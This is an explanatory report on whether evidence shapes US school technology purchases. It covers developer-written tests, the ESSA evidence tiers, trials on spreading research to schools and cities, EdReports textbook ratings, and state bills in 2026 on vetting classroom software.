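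### Tests that developers write

A company can also write the test. Robert Slavin, who ran the Johns Hopkins research centre where Wolf worked, explained in a HuffPost blog post why his review site ignored results from tests that researchers or developers had made. A vocabulary program's developer might test the words the program teaches. Pupils in the comparison group may never have met those words, so they score lower even if their general vocabulary is just as good. Making the test more reliable would not remove this bias.

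Slavin cited Marta Pellegrini's analysis of the reading and maths studies that the clearinghouse had accepted. The average effect was 0.52 SD on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 SD on independent tests. Within studies that used both kinds of test, the gap was larger, at 0.48 SD in reading and 0.45 SD in maths. A vendor could therefore run a sound randomised trial, report its result accurately and still give buyers a badly inflated idea of how much the product would raise their state test scores.

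In 2023, Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin analyzed 373 clearinghouse studies with 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by EdCentral. They sorted tests by who wrote them and by whether they covered a whole subject or one part of it. Effects were larger on tests written by people with a possible stake in the program than on independent tests, and neither study quality nor how schools had used the programs explained the gap. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

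In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) found a smaller gap than Slavin did. They analysed pupils' answers to individual questions on 54 tests from 32 randomised trials, and effects were 0.14 SD larger on tests that researchers had made for the study than on independent tests. The gap may be smaller because most of these trials had more than 1,000 pupils, and small studies tend to report larger effects. A few questions very close to the lessons, which Gilbert and Soland suspected were driving the results, accounted for only about 15 percent of the gap. In an earlier study that they cite, removing a single question cut one program's effect by 40 percent.

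A specialised test can be useful because it may detect gains that a state exam misses. If the exam has only a few questions on fractions, it could miss a real gain from software that teaches nothing else. A teacher who wants help with fractions might reasonably care about the narrower result. But districts answer for their scores on the state exam, and a vendor that reports both results lets them weigh the two.

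### Why buyers discount vendors' evidence

Buyers have noticed the problem, at least in general terms. Morrison and colleagues found that satisfaction with vendors' evidence was low but varied by job. It was highest among principals, 57.8 percent of whom were at least somewhat satisfied, and lowest among technology directors, at 30.5 percent.

*Educators Wary of Ed-Tech Company Research* (Molnar and Davis, 2018) reported that 76 percent of 1,124 educators surveyed in 2018 thought edtech vendors were not qualified to do valid research on their own products, yet 48 percent looked for information on vendors' websites. The article calls the sample nationally representative, but 60 percent of the respondents belonged to an educational technology association, so they probably knew more about such products than most teachers.

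Vendors' websites gave reason for doubt. In 2020 The Hechinger Report found dozens of companies that promoted their products with little or poor evidence. Edgenuity, which sells online courses, advertised an eightfold rise in maths pass rates at a Utah high school, but had started counting two years before the school introduced the courses. Matific said its maths games were proven to raise results by 34 percent. According to the study behind that claim, nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to the games, since pupils also learn from ordinary teaching. The Hechinger Report also found seven cases in which a company gave its product a better evidence rating than Slavin's site did.

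Discounting such claims is sensible, but it also hurts vendors with sound evidence. If buyers cannot easily tell good trials from bad ones, a vendor that spent $500,000 on a good trial gets little credit, hardly more than one that spent $50,000 on a bad one. Suppose the cheaper study, with a test that favours the product and loose rules about whom to count, has a 60 percent chance of a favourable result, and the vendor can hide an unfavourable one. In the earlier example, the study would pay for itself if one buyer in a hundred accepted it as proof. Buyers who ask for "research" without saying what kind are therefore likely to get cheap studies.

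District requirements are probably too vague to prevent this. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, a survey of 607 district technology leaders, found that 56 percent of districts require vendors to supply information on product safety, and fewer require information on whether a product's design is based on evidence. A vendor could meet such a requirement without having measured how its product affects pupils.

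### What an evidence badge proves

Published evidence seems to be spreading among popular products. Instructure publishes a yearly list of the 40 digital tools that American schools use most. According to eSchool News, 45 percent of the tools on the 2025 list (18 tools) had published research that met the standards of the Every Student Succeeds Act, up from 32 percent (about 13 tools) a year earlier. Some of the increase may have come from changes in which tools made the list, rather than from new studies of the same tools.

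The 45 percent also covers any level of evidence, as ClassLink noted, including Level IV, the law's lowest tier. A product can reach Level IV without any results if it has a well-defined study planned or under way, according to Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*. Level IV is attractive to vendors because it costs little and a planned study can't have a null result.

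Instructure's next report shows how much the tier matters. *As AI and Screen Time Scrutiny Rise* (2026), the company's announcement of the findings, covers 150 widely used tools. Of those built for education, 40 percent had evidence at some level. The breakdown was:

- Level I, the strongest: 2 percent
- Level II: 5 percent
- Level III: 14 percent
- Level IV: 19 percent

The announcement describes these percentages as shares of the tools that have evidence, but they add up to 40, so they must be shares of all the education tools. Only 21 percent had shown any positive result that met the standards. If the 18 tools with research on the 2025 list had the same mix, eight or nine would be at Level IV and about one would be at Level I.

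Instructure has a commercial interest in these counts. In 2025 it promoted its own "evidence-as-a-service" when it announced the 45 percent figure, and in its 2026 announcement it noted that its course platform, Canvas, has Level III research. A company that sells such services benefits if districts believe that demand for evidence is rising or that most products lack it. That does not make the counts wrong, and others can check the studies used for the 2026 report, which were published and had been verified by recognised outside reviewers.

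Level IV has a legitimate purpose, because somebody has to use a new product before anyone can study it. The badge is more useful as a reminder to follow up than as a recommendation. A district that buys a Level IV product can ask at renewal whether the planned study took place and what it found.

### Too slow and too expensive

Vendors object that the research their critics want does not suit their products. Mitch Weisburgh, then president of the Education Technology Industry Network, told Molnar and Davis that edtech had copied the pharmaceutical industry's kind of research, and that for education it is "too big, too expensive, and it takes too long". Some academics partly agree, including Sims, Anders and colleagues, who argue in *Experimental education research* that small effects and wide confidence intervals have limited the practical usefulness of education trials.

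The objection about speed is strong, since the federal study reported on software that was five or six years old. Rapid product change also makes trials less worthwhile for vendors. If a result in the example stayed current for one year instead of three, 69 percent of buyers would have to insist on evidence for the $500,000 trial to pay off. A faster, $100,000 trial would lower that share to 32 percent if it were as likely to produce a clear result. That is a big condition, because cheap trials usually have fewer pupils and therefore wider margins of error.

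Weisburgh's network responded with new research guidelines that gave more attention to how schools use a product and how it affects particular groups of pupils. Buyers want that information, but reporting results for many groups gives a vendor more chances to find a flattering one. If a program had no effect and a study reported on ten separate groups, the chance of at least one statistically significant gain would be about 22 percent.

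Vendors run few large trials because such trials are expensive and slow. But a quick, cheap study can still use an independent test, count every pupil and report a disappointing result, so cost and speed do not excuse the weaknesses in the studies that vendors do publish.

AI features have made the timing problem harder. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined ten providers, including four of the country's ten largest publishers of instructional materials. Only one had third-party evidence that its AI features improved results, as Apfel reported for EdSurge in September 2026. Sara Kloek of the Software & Information Industry Association replied that for some vendors the research "just may not be there yet".

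Vendors can also add AI to a product that schools already own without announcing it. Matt Moyer, a Pennsylvania principal, told Apfel that some of his school's tools turned out to have AI that nobody had mentioned. A buyer can learn little about the new feature from an evidence badge awarded before the update. Lora Kaiser, who runs the Center for Education Market Dynamics, wants vendors to let schools choose whether to accept AI updates. That would also give districts a chance to ask for evidence before the software changes.

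## Experiments on whether evidence changes decisions

Experiments can come closer than buyers' own accounts to settling whether evidence changes purchases. Researchers can give evidence to randomly chosen decision-makers and compare their decisions with those of the others. They can also run trials for an organisation and check later whether it acted on the results. The studies closest to software buying concern teaching advice sent to English schools, letters from American cities to their residents, and tax reminders in Brazil.

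### The Literacy Octopus trials

England's Education Endowment Foundation wanted to know whether sending research to schools improves pupils' literacy. The National Foundation for Educational Research ran two parallel trials in a total of 13,323 primary schools. About 10,500 were sent or offered something, and the rest served as comparison groups.

*'Literacy Octopus' Dissemination Trial* (Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues, 2017) describes the larger trial, which randomly assigned 12,500 schools, more than 80 percent of the primary schools in England, to five groups of 2,500. From spring 2015, four organisations each contacted the headteachers of one group, and the fifth group received nothing. One organisation sent a booklet on teaching reading, another sent a link to recorded conference talks, and a third gave schools a free subscription to a website of step-by-step teaching guides. The fourth,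 at the University of York, sent a magazine, a fortnightly email and access to a searchable database of evaluated programs, much like the What Works Clearinghouse.

The schools had not asked for any of this, and nobody checked whether they read it. Pupils in each of the four groups scored about 0.01 SD higher than the comparison group in the summer 2016 national English tests, which pupils sit at the end of primary school. The confidence intervals ran from −0.01 to 0.03 SD, which is unusually narrow for an education trial.

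The smaller trial added some support for schools. In *Evidence-based literacy support* (2017), Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues report approaching about 10,800 schools, of which 823 joined. They assigned 60 schools to each of nine versions of the help and 283 to a comparison group. Some versions consisted of materials alone. Others added an invitation, for example to an after-school training session or to a fair where developers presented their tested programs. The estimated effects ran from −0.04 to 0.03 SD, each with a margin of error of about 0.12 SD.

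These schools had volunteered, yet 42 percent of those offered help did not engage with it at all, and another 20 percent engaged less than the organisers expected. Schools that engaged more did not get better results.

One possible explanation was that schools needed more time. In January 2019 the team added results for the pupils who sat the tests in summer 2017. In the larger trial, all four effects were within 0.005 SD of zero. In the smaller trial, they ranged from −0.05 to 0.10 SD, and every interval included zero.

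Lord and colleagues concluded that simply sending out research is not an effective way to raise pupils' scores. The larger trial supports that conclusion well, but it is much weaker evidence that schools ignored the research. A summary can raise scores only if teachers read it and change their teaching, and if the change works. Suppose the mailing led half of the schools in a group to adopt a practice that raised scores by 0.06 SD, the average in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's trials. The average effect across the group would have been:

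½ × 0.06 SD = 0.03 SD

That is just inside the interval, so the trial cannot rule out that many schools acted on what they received. In the smaller trial, the result might have looked like zero even if every school had adopted such a practice.

The smaller trial also used a more direct measure, a questionnaire about teachers' attitudes to research, knowledge of it and use of it in choosing how to teach. No version of the help did detectably better than the comparison group on any of the six scales. But few teachers replied. For four of the scales, the team had answers from only 14 to 26 of the 60 schools in each group, and it said it had limited confidence in the result.

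Of 120 teachers who reported some involvement, 80 percent said it had changed their classroom practice, mostly "a little". Those changes may have been too small or too rare to affect scores, or they may not have helped. In the comparison schools, about four in five of the teachers who answered a survey had also used outside advice on literacy, from training or websites.

### What cities did after their own trials

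American cities provide a more direct test, because researchers could check what each city did after a trial. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation meant to make people more likely to act. In one trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then counted how many paid within three months. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 percent.

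The cities were well placed to act on the results. City staff had helped design the messages, lawyers and communications staff had dealt with most objections beforehand, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. The Behavioural Insights Team also wrote each city a short report and presented the findings. Of the 15 staff members who recalled a result years later, 14 recalled it correctly.

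Over the year starting in March 2021, the researchers asked each department what it was sending out and requested copies. They counted a message as adopted if the city had used a tested version at any time after the trial. Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 messages, or 27 percent.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 25 percent of the messages with a zero or negative estimated effect, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 percent of those with a significant positive effect. Whether the city had already been sending a message of that kind mattered far more. The adoption rate was 67 percent when it had and the trial only tested new wording, compared with 12 percent when the city had created the message for the trial.

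The table combines the two comparisons. Its counts follow from the percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues published.

| | Significant gain | No significant gain | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent such a message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| All trials | 10 of 33 (30%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |

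Cities that were revising an existing message adopted nearly every successful version and about half of the others. When the message was new, they kept only one of 23 successful ones. Adopting every message with a positive estimate would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The messages that cities did adopt improved them by 0.89 points, about a third as much.

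### Why the researchers blame inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, an organisation's tendency to keep doing what its routines, staff and budgets already support. A city that mails a tax notice every year already has someone who sends it and can paste in better wording. After a trial of a new message, someone has to find time for the extra work of sending it again. Consistent with this account, cities that did not adopt a new message sent nothing, rather than some other version.

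The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. Printing and postage might have deterred cities from continuing a new letter, but the gap was nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing. Cities that already sent messages might have been better run, but the gap was just as large between trials within the same city. Officials might have had more faith in the messages they already sent. DellaVigna and colleagues think this unlikely, because a city would need more faith in an idea to set up a new mailing for it.

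They also asked city staff what would help them adopt successful messages. Of seven options, staff rated priority from senior decision-makers as the most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as the least. One respondent said that when a manager does not expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

The researchers make a good case for inertia, but they reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Cities were not randomly assigned to have an existing message, so some unmeasured difference between the two kinds of trial could still explain part of the gap. Only ten cities had trials of both kinds, which limits the comparison within cities.

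The finding that evidence mattered little is less well supported. Adoption rates differed by 5 percentage points between trials with significant results and the other trials, but with 33 trials in one group and 40 in the other, the margin of error is about 21 points. Even if cities were almost twice as likely to adopt a message after a significant result, a sample this small might not have shown it. Adoption also rose with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, although that difference was not statistically significant either.

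The contrast between 9 of 10 and 5 of 11 is the best sign in the data that evidence matters once a routine exists, but even this is uncertain. It comes from 21 trials, and if the results made no difference to cities that already sent a message, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time.

Cities may also have used the evidence in ways the main measure missed. Some told the researchers that a trial had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or to run more trials, and such reports were more common after significant results. These are self-reports, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

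### Telling mayors about research

Every city in that study had run a trial, so the study cannot show how hearing about evidence affects people who would not otherwise have had it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Research Affects Policy* with two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, and asked them to predict how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. Each official had tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a real trial had found. The researchers estimated that officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. After seeing a result, most officials moved their predictions towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

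The officials paid more for large studies and gave them more weight, but not nearly enough by a simple statistical standard. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. If precision depends only on sample size, officials should have given the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it about 1.8 times as much. Buyers who weigh studies this way would give too much credit to a small, flattering trial from a vendor.

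For the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, and they also saw a sample letter and took home a printed summary.

The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the comparison group, 32 percent were sending some form of tax reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 21. Among all those invited, most of whom did not attend, the increase was about 4 points. Mayors and tax officials gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

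It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Some may have learned for the first time that reminder letters existed, or been reminded that unpaid taxes were a problem. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

### Which studies education officials prefer

Nozomi Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, ran an experiment with people closer to those who choose school software, the staff of state and local education agencies in the United States. More than 2,000 officials saw pairs of studies on the same topic and chose the one they would find more useful for their decisions, according to *What it takes for research to grab the attention of policymakers*, a summary by the US teacher-policy group NCTQ. Nakajima varied the studies' features at random, so the officials' choices show how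 much weight they gave each feature without their having to explain.

Officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that they had only a small and statistically insignificant preference for randomised trials over correlational studies. In the think tank's own survey of officials, telling them that a study was a randomised trial did not make them more likely to change their minds.

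This combination could mislead a software buyer. A vendor can easily compare light and heavy users among 50,000 pupils. The large sample makes the comparison precise, but it is still biased if the heavy users were more motivated to begin with. An official who considers size and local fit but not method might prefer that comparison to a randomised trial with 2,000 pupils in another state.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, varied the costs, effects, political context and evaluation methods of programs, and found that effect size, context and feasibility most influenced policymakers' recommendations. Considering effect size is sensible, but buyers who do so without asking about the evaluation method will tend to favour developers' own studies, which report larger effects on average.

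### How the results fit together

The Brazilian and American results conflict less than they appear to. In Brazil, hearing the evidence raised the use of tax reminders by about 10 percentage points, an effect that Hjort and colleagues could only just detect with answers from nearly 1,500 municipalities. An effect that large would fall well within the margin of error of the study of 73 city trials. The two studies also measured different things. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who were offered evidence with mayors who were not, whereas DellaVigna and colleagues compared strong results with weak ones among cities that had all seen their results.

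The Brazilian and English results probably differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Take-up was similar, with about four in ten invited mayors attending the session and about four in ten schools in the smaller English trial engaging as much as the organisers had hoped. But Hjort and colleagues measured whether towns sent the reminder letters, while the English trials measured test scores. The mayors had heard that reminders raise tax compliance by about 12 percent. If that held in their towns, a 4-percentage-point rise in the share of towns sending them would have raised average compliance by about half a percent, which a study of that size would probably have missed.

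The advice differed too. The mayors heard about one cheap measure from an organisation they trusted and had a template to copy, while English headteachers received a range of ideas that somebody still had to turn into lessons.

DellaVigna and colleagues also looked for inertia in the Brazilian data. In their reanalysis, the session was far more likely to persuade a town to adopt the recommended wording if the town was already sending letters. But the estimate is imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well. They also cite a study of innovations funded by the US foreign aid agency, which found that those using existing distribution networks were three times as likely to spread widely. Existing networks may also have been cheaper to use, so that result doesn't clearly show inertia either.

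### From letters to software

Buying software is harder than rewording a letter because a district has to find the money, connect the product to its systems and train teachers. Its evidence also usually comes from schools in other districts. If cities with free, local evidence did not keep using most of the new messages that worked, there are even more points at which a district could fail to act on a good finding.

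Other differences might give evidence more influence on software purchases. A letter can lapse without anyone deciding to stop it, but a purchase usually needs a decision and a signature, so somebody has an occasion to ask about results. Software vendors also have salespeople, who have every reason to show a district a good trial and press for a decision, and no reason to do so with a bad one. Favourable findings may therefore spread much more widely.

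A district that already pays for maths practice software resembles a city that already sends a tax notice, because it has a budget line and staff who run the product. Evidence could plausibly affect which maths product it buys next, particularly when a contract or textbook cycle ends. Switching still takes more work than rewording a notice, since teachers have to learn the new product. A district with no such software is more like a city starting a new mailing, and a good trial alone may not be enough to persuade it to buy any.

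Inertia would affect cancellations differently. When a city took no action after testing a new message, the message stopped, but a district often finds it easier to keep a product that is already in regular use. The leaders Fullerton and Miller interviewed said they seldom dropped products for failing to help pupils. Inertia could therefore stop districts from adopting good new products and lead them to keep weak old ones.

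The Brazilian experiment resembles school purchasing less closely, because a mayor could act on the tax research without choosing between rival products and with less need to persuade a committee. Nakajima's officials work in education, but their choice between two studies required no spending or commitment. None of these studies measures how often a trial changes a software purchase, and the 67 and 12 percent figures from the city trials are not estimates of that rate.

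## Rules that tie school funding and approval to evidence

A district can ignore a trial's results with little consequence unless its funding or approval depends on evidence. Federal law has required evidence for some grants since 2015, and many states publish lists of textbooks that districts may or must choose from. In 2026, several state legislatures considered similar rules for classroom software.

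### The four evidence tiers

Under the Every Student Succeeds Act, an activity counts as "evidence-based" if it fits any of four tiers. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) gives the legal definitions and the extra conditions the department applies when awarding competitive grants.

| Tier | Study the law requires | Result the law requires | Extra conditions for competitive grants |
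|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-run experiment, such as a randomised trial | Statistically significant gain | At least 350 pupils, more than one site, and the What Works Clearinghouse's top rating |
| 2. Moderate | At least one well-run quasi-experiment | Statistically significant gain | At least 350 pupils, more than one site, and a pass under the clearinghouse's standards |
| 3. Promising | At least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for differences between groups | Statistically significant gain | No minimum size |
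| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that the activity is likely to help, plus continuing efforts to examine its effects | None | An account of how the activity should work, informed by research |

A correlational study might compare pupils who used a program heavily with pupils who used it little, after adjusting for their earlier scores.

One favourable study is enough for any of the top three tiers, even if other studies find no significant effect. If a vendor ran five trials of a product that did nothing, the chance of at least one significant gain would be about 12 percent. Under the grant criteria, however, a significant harmful effect can keep a product out of the top two tiers.

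The tiers also set no minimum effect size. In a comparison of 50,000 pupils, a gain of 0.02 standard deviations (SD) would be statistically significant, though it would move an average pupil only from the 50th percentile to the 51st. In a trial with the usual margin of error of 0.12 SD, a program with a true effect of 0.10 SD would reach significance only a little over a third of the time. The less effective program could therefore earn a tier when the more effective one does not.

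Products with no results can qualify under the fourth tier. A company launching a fractions game, for example, can cite research showing that practice with quick feedback helps pupils, explain how the game provides such practice, and arrange for a university to study the game the following year. The game then counts as evidence-based before anyone has measured its effect on pupils. The legal definition sets no deadline for the study and no penalty for a poor result, and the department's version for competitive grants does not mention a study.

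Most of the evidence for school interventions falls in this tier, according to *ESSA Evidence Tiers*, a vendor's guide for schools. In Instructure's 2026 count of popular tools, nearly half of the education products with any evidence were at this level.

Schools also have to work out which tier a product belongs in. Evidence for ESSA, a review site that Johns Hopkins University researchers set up, does this for them. Its *Standards and Procedures* (2023) called the tiers "a giant step forward" but added that the law gives educators too little detail to judge programs easily. According to the 2026 edition, reviewers reassess programs already on the site whenever they change their standards, so a product's tier there can change without any new research.

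### Which money depends on the tiers

Only a small part of federal spending must go to approaches in the top three tiers. States must set aside 7 percent of Title I, the main federal grant for schools with many poor pupils, to improve struggling schools. Districts and schools can spend this money only on such approaches. It comes to about $1.3 billion a year, well under 1 percent of what American public schools spend. Elsewhere the fourth tier is usually enough, and some federal programs encourage evidence without requiring it.

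Iowa shows how a state can apply the rule. According to *Evidence-Based Practices*, a state guide, schools in "extended comprehensive" support must either use a state-approved approach or work with the state's education department and show that an alternative meets one of the top three tiers. Iowa encourages but does not require schools in a second support category to use approved approaches.

Such a rule works only if somebody keeps testing products. Bellwether's *K-12 Education Research* (2025) lists the federal research grants that the Trump administration cancelled in 2025. They include $3 million for an evaluation of supplementary maths products in low-performing schools, the schools most likely to need products in the top three tiers.

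No published study appears to have compared what schools bought before and after the tiers took effect. States must identify at least the lowest-performing 5 percent of Title I schools for support, so researchers could compare what schools just below and just above the cutoff buy.

The closest available evidence is about vendors. Instructure found that the share of popular tools with published research rose, but the rise came about nine years after the law passed, so the law alone is unlikely to explain it. Tighter school budgets may have made vendors more eager to show evidence.

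### State approved lists

In some states, officials or reviewers examine textbooks and programs and publish a list of the ones that pass before districts start comparing products. Some of these states offer the list as advice, while others require districts to follow it. Smith and colleagues write that products typically need to meet evidence requirements, such as a particular federal tier, to get on a list.

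EdReports' *Beyond Selection* (2025) cites an EdWeek Market Brief survey which found that state lists had become much more important in how districts judged materials, especially in English. A big state's preferences can also change what publishers sell elsewhere. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the political leanings of large states such as Texas once shaped much of the content of the country's textbooks, because those states bought so many.

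A mandatory list does not guarantee better materials. LaVenia compared ratings with classroom use in an analysis for EdReports and found no link between recommended lists and the share of materials in use that matched academic standards. That share was lower in states with mandatory lists. Part of the difference may be because EdReports built its reviews around the Common Core standards, and a state with its own standards might have good reason to approve different books.

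### How EdReports rates textbooks

EdReports launched in 2015 because publishers were calling their books "Common Core-aligned" with little justification. A team of five reviewers, many of them current or former teachers, evaluates each product, according to Jacobson (2024) in *Critics call 'consumer reports' of school curriculum slow to adapt*. Over four to six months, they judge whether the product meets the standards and is easy for teachers and pupils to use. Products that meet expectations get a green rating, and those that partly meet them get a yellow one.

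The reviewers need only the materials, so they can cover a market that trials could not. By 2018 they had reviewed 98 percent of the known year-long English courses and 95 percent of the maths courses, according to LaVenia. By contrast, half of the What Works Clearinghouse entries that Nelson analysed had no eligible study.

Some districts use the ratings to draw up a shortlist. Jacobson reports that an assistant superintendent in Bolivar, Missouri, assured the school board that every reading program under consideration had earned the top rating. The Fordham Institute's *School districts struggle to adopt high-quality curriculums* reports that leaders in Wake County, North Carolina, shortlisted a few highly rated options after a 50 percent cut to the textbook budget, then made the final choice with teachers and the community. They chose free online materials, which let them spend some of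 the remaining money on training teachers.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. LaVenia found only a small link between good reviews and wider use, about 1 percent more teachers for each year a review had been public. Products with weaker reviews lost teachers at about the same rate.

Publishers may have changed more than buyers. In 2018, 28 percent of the maths materials on the market met EdReports' criteria. In its 2021 annual report, EdReports put the share at 44 percent of those it had reviewed. The English share rose only from 49 percent to just over 50. If publishers revised their maths books to get a green rating, a district could have bought better-aligned books without looking at the ratings. But the figures could also have risen because new publishers entered the market.

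### Criticism of the ratings

Kareem Weaver, a literacy advocate in Oakland, told Jacobson that EdReports would do more good if its reviews considered evidence of effectiveness. Eric Hirsch, its founder, replied that solid independent evidence on a particular curriculum is rare, though he conceded that EdReports could make such evidence easier to find.

Hirsch is right about the shortage, but evidence did exist for some products with lower ratings. Superkids, a reading program, received a yellow rating even though at least two independent studies had linked it to significant gains. Bookworms, which also had supportive research, received yellow too. Into Reading, from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, received a green rating despite complaints that it overloaded teachers with units and worksheets. Hirsch acknowledged that "bloat" was a problem and said publishers were reluctant to remove features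 some teachers liked.

Any single rating matters less than whether alignment with standards predicts learning. The Center for American Progress (2018) notes that studies assigning curricula at random have found differences in pupils' results, so a district's choice of curriculum can affect how much pupils learn. Those studies do not show that green-rated courses produce the larger gains. A course could cover every standard for the year and still teach fractions badly.

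A rating, like a trial, can go out of date. The Fordham Institute notes that ratings may vary between versions of a curriculum, and that public information often omits which edition a district uses. EdReports reviewed one program from the nonprofit publisher Collaborative Classroom four times in three years because its features had changed. Kelly Stuart, the publisher's president, told Jacobson that a for-profit company would have felt "a tremendous amount of pressure" to conform and get all green ratings.

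### Reading laws

Since 2013, 40 states have passed laws supporting evidence-based reading instruction, according to EdReports' *Beyond Selection*. Some set specific requirements for curriculum or teacher training, and many favour phonics, which teaches children to link letters with sounds and build words from them.

Mississippi's 2013 law required schools to use research-based programs with struggling readers. Bellwether reports that a federally funded regional laboratory helped the state gather data and prepare resources for teachers. From 2013 to 2024, the state's weakest fourth-grade readers made some of the largest gains in the country. Those gains don't show that the law caused all of the improvement, much less that the choice of programs did. Mississippi also trained teachers and made weak readers repeat third grade, and repeating a grade can by itself raise fourth-grade scores.

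By May 2024, at least ten other states had banned "three-cueing", a practice in which teachers encourage children to work out an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text or from pictures.

These laws follow trial evidence more closely on teaching methods than on products. The What Works Clearinghouse's 2009 guide, for example, found strong evidence for teaching basic reading skills in small groups. A ban on three-cueing goes beyond such evidence, because a trial may show that a phonics program beats ordinary teaching without measuring the harm done by any one practice within it.

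The gap widens when officials turn a method into a list of approved products. Ohio at first approved only reading programs that EdReports had rated green, which excluded Superkids. Tami Morrison, a teacher and school board member, wrote to the state that the list "takes us three steps backward". The state added Superkids after its publisher, Zaner-Bloser, appealed. A list based on studies of pupils' results would probably have included Superkids from the start, but that list would have been short.

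The laws did change what companies and reviewers did. EdReports announced that from June 2024 a reading program would need to teach phonics and fluency to earn a green rating, and that its reviewers would check for three-cueing. Experts told Jacobson that some companies were "overstuffing" their products by adding phonics lessons without removing older ones. Overstuffing costs much less than a trial, and it lets teachers keep using the old lessons.

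### Laws on vetting classroom software

The federal government has left rules on school software to the states. The Department of Education closed its educational technology office in March 2025, according to THE Journal's *With Little Federal Guidance, States Take on Screen Time Themselves* (2026). In an August 2026 letter, the department urged states and districts to ask whether a tool works, for whom and under what conditions. The letter created no rules, according to EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts*.

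Vermont came closest to requiring approval. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026), the bill as introduced, no school could have used a product after June 2027 unless the state had certified it. Officials would have considered:

- fit with state curriculum standards
- advantages over non-digital methods
- whether the company had designed the product for education
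- features such as location tracking, targeted advertising and artificial intelligence

The second item came closest to a test of learning, but a vendor could have satisfied it with an argument instead of a trial.

Legislators then removed most of the bill. The version the House passed in March, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.650* (2026), reduced certification to a review and a report. Senators added a two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools and later dropped it, according to *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a summary of the session by the law firm DRM. The remaining provisions became part of a wider privacy law, the Vermont General Assembly's *No. 138* (2026), which the governor signed on 16 June. From 1 January 2027, vendors must register, list their products and the schools that pay for them, and attest that each product complies with privacy law, but they need not show that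 their products have any effect on learning.

Utah's legislature considered a more direct test. An early March version of the Utah Legislature's *Software in Education Amendments* (2026) would have required vendors to verify that their software was "academically effective". The software would have had to contribute to "measurable academic progress or skill development when used as intended". Two problems familiar from vendors' own studies would have remained:

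- Pupils make measurable progress in most classes, so a vendor could have met the definition without a comparison group.
- The phrase "when used as intended" would have let a vendor count only the few pupils who used the product as directed.

Vendors could also have certified their own products instead of using an outside evaluator, meaning one they neither controlled nor paid according to the result. That is a sound definition of independence, but vendors with a choice would have had little reason to pay for an outside evaluator. The state would have audited districts at least once every three years from July 2029, mostly to check that they held the right documents.

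Nine days later, a new version replaced all of this. The bill that the Utah Legislature passed requires the state board of education to study software in schools and publish guidance. The governor signed it on 18 March, according to Coffey (2026), in *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process*.

Elsewhere, legislators have proposed similar rules without yet enacting them:

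- In Missouri, a Missouri House of Representatives bill would require an independent review showing that software is academically effective before any pupil uses it. It does not appear to have become law.
- In West Virginia, delegates introduced the West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 5495* (2026), which resembles Utah's early version, on 13 February, and it went to committee. It does not appear to have become law either.
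- Rhode Island's House passed a bill in April 2026 to stop software companies from using location data, or a device's camera and microphone outside school activities. Coffey reported in May that it was before a Senate committee. It covers privacy, not learning.

Industry groups fought these proposals. Coffey quotes Keith Krueger, who leads the Consortium for School Networking, as saying legislators were moving so fast that they "haven't thought through the implications". The Software & Information Industry Association warned that Rhode Island's bill would burden schools and take away useful tools.

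The number of products alone would make strict certification difficult. eSchool News reports that the average district's staff and pupils used 2,982 different digital tools in 2024–25. One state employee spending two working days on each would take about 27 years to review them all. Running a £500,000 trial of each would cost about £1.5 billion. A state could reasonably limit certification to the products that pupils use most, but none of these bills took that approach.

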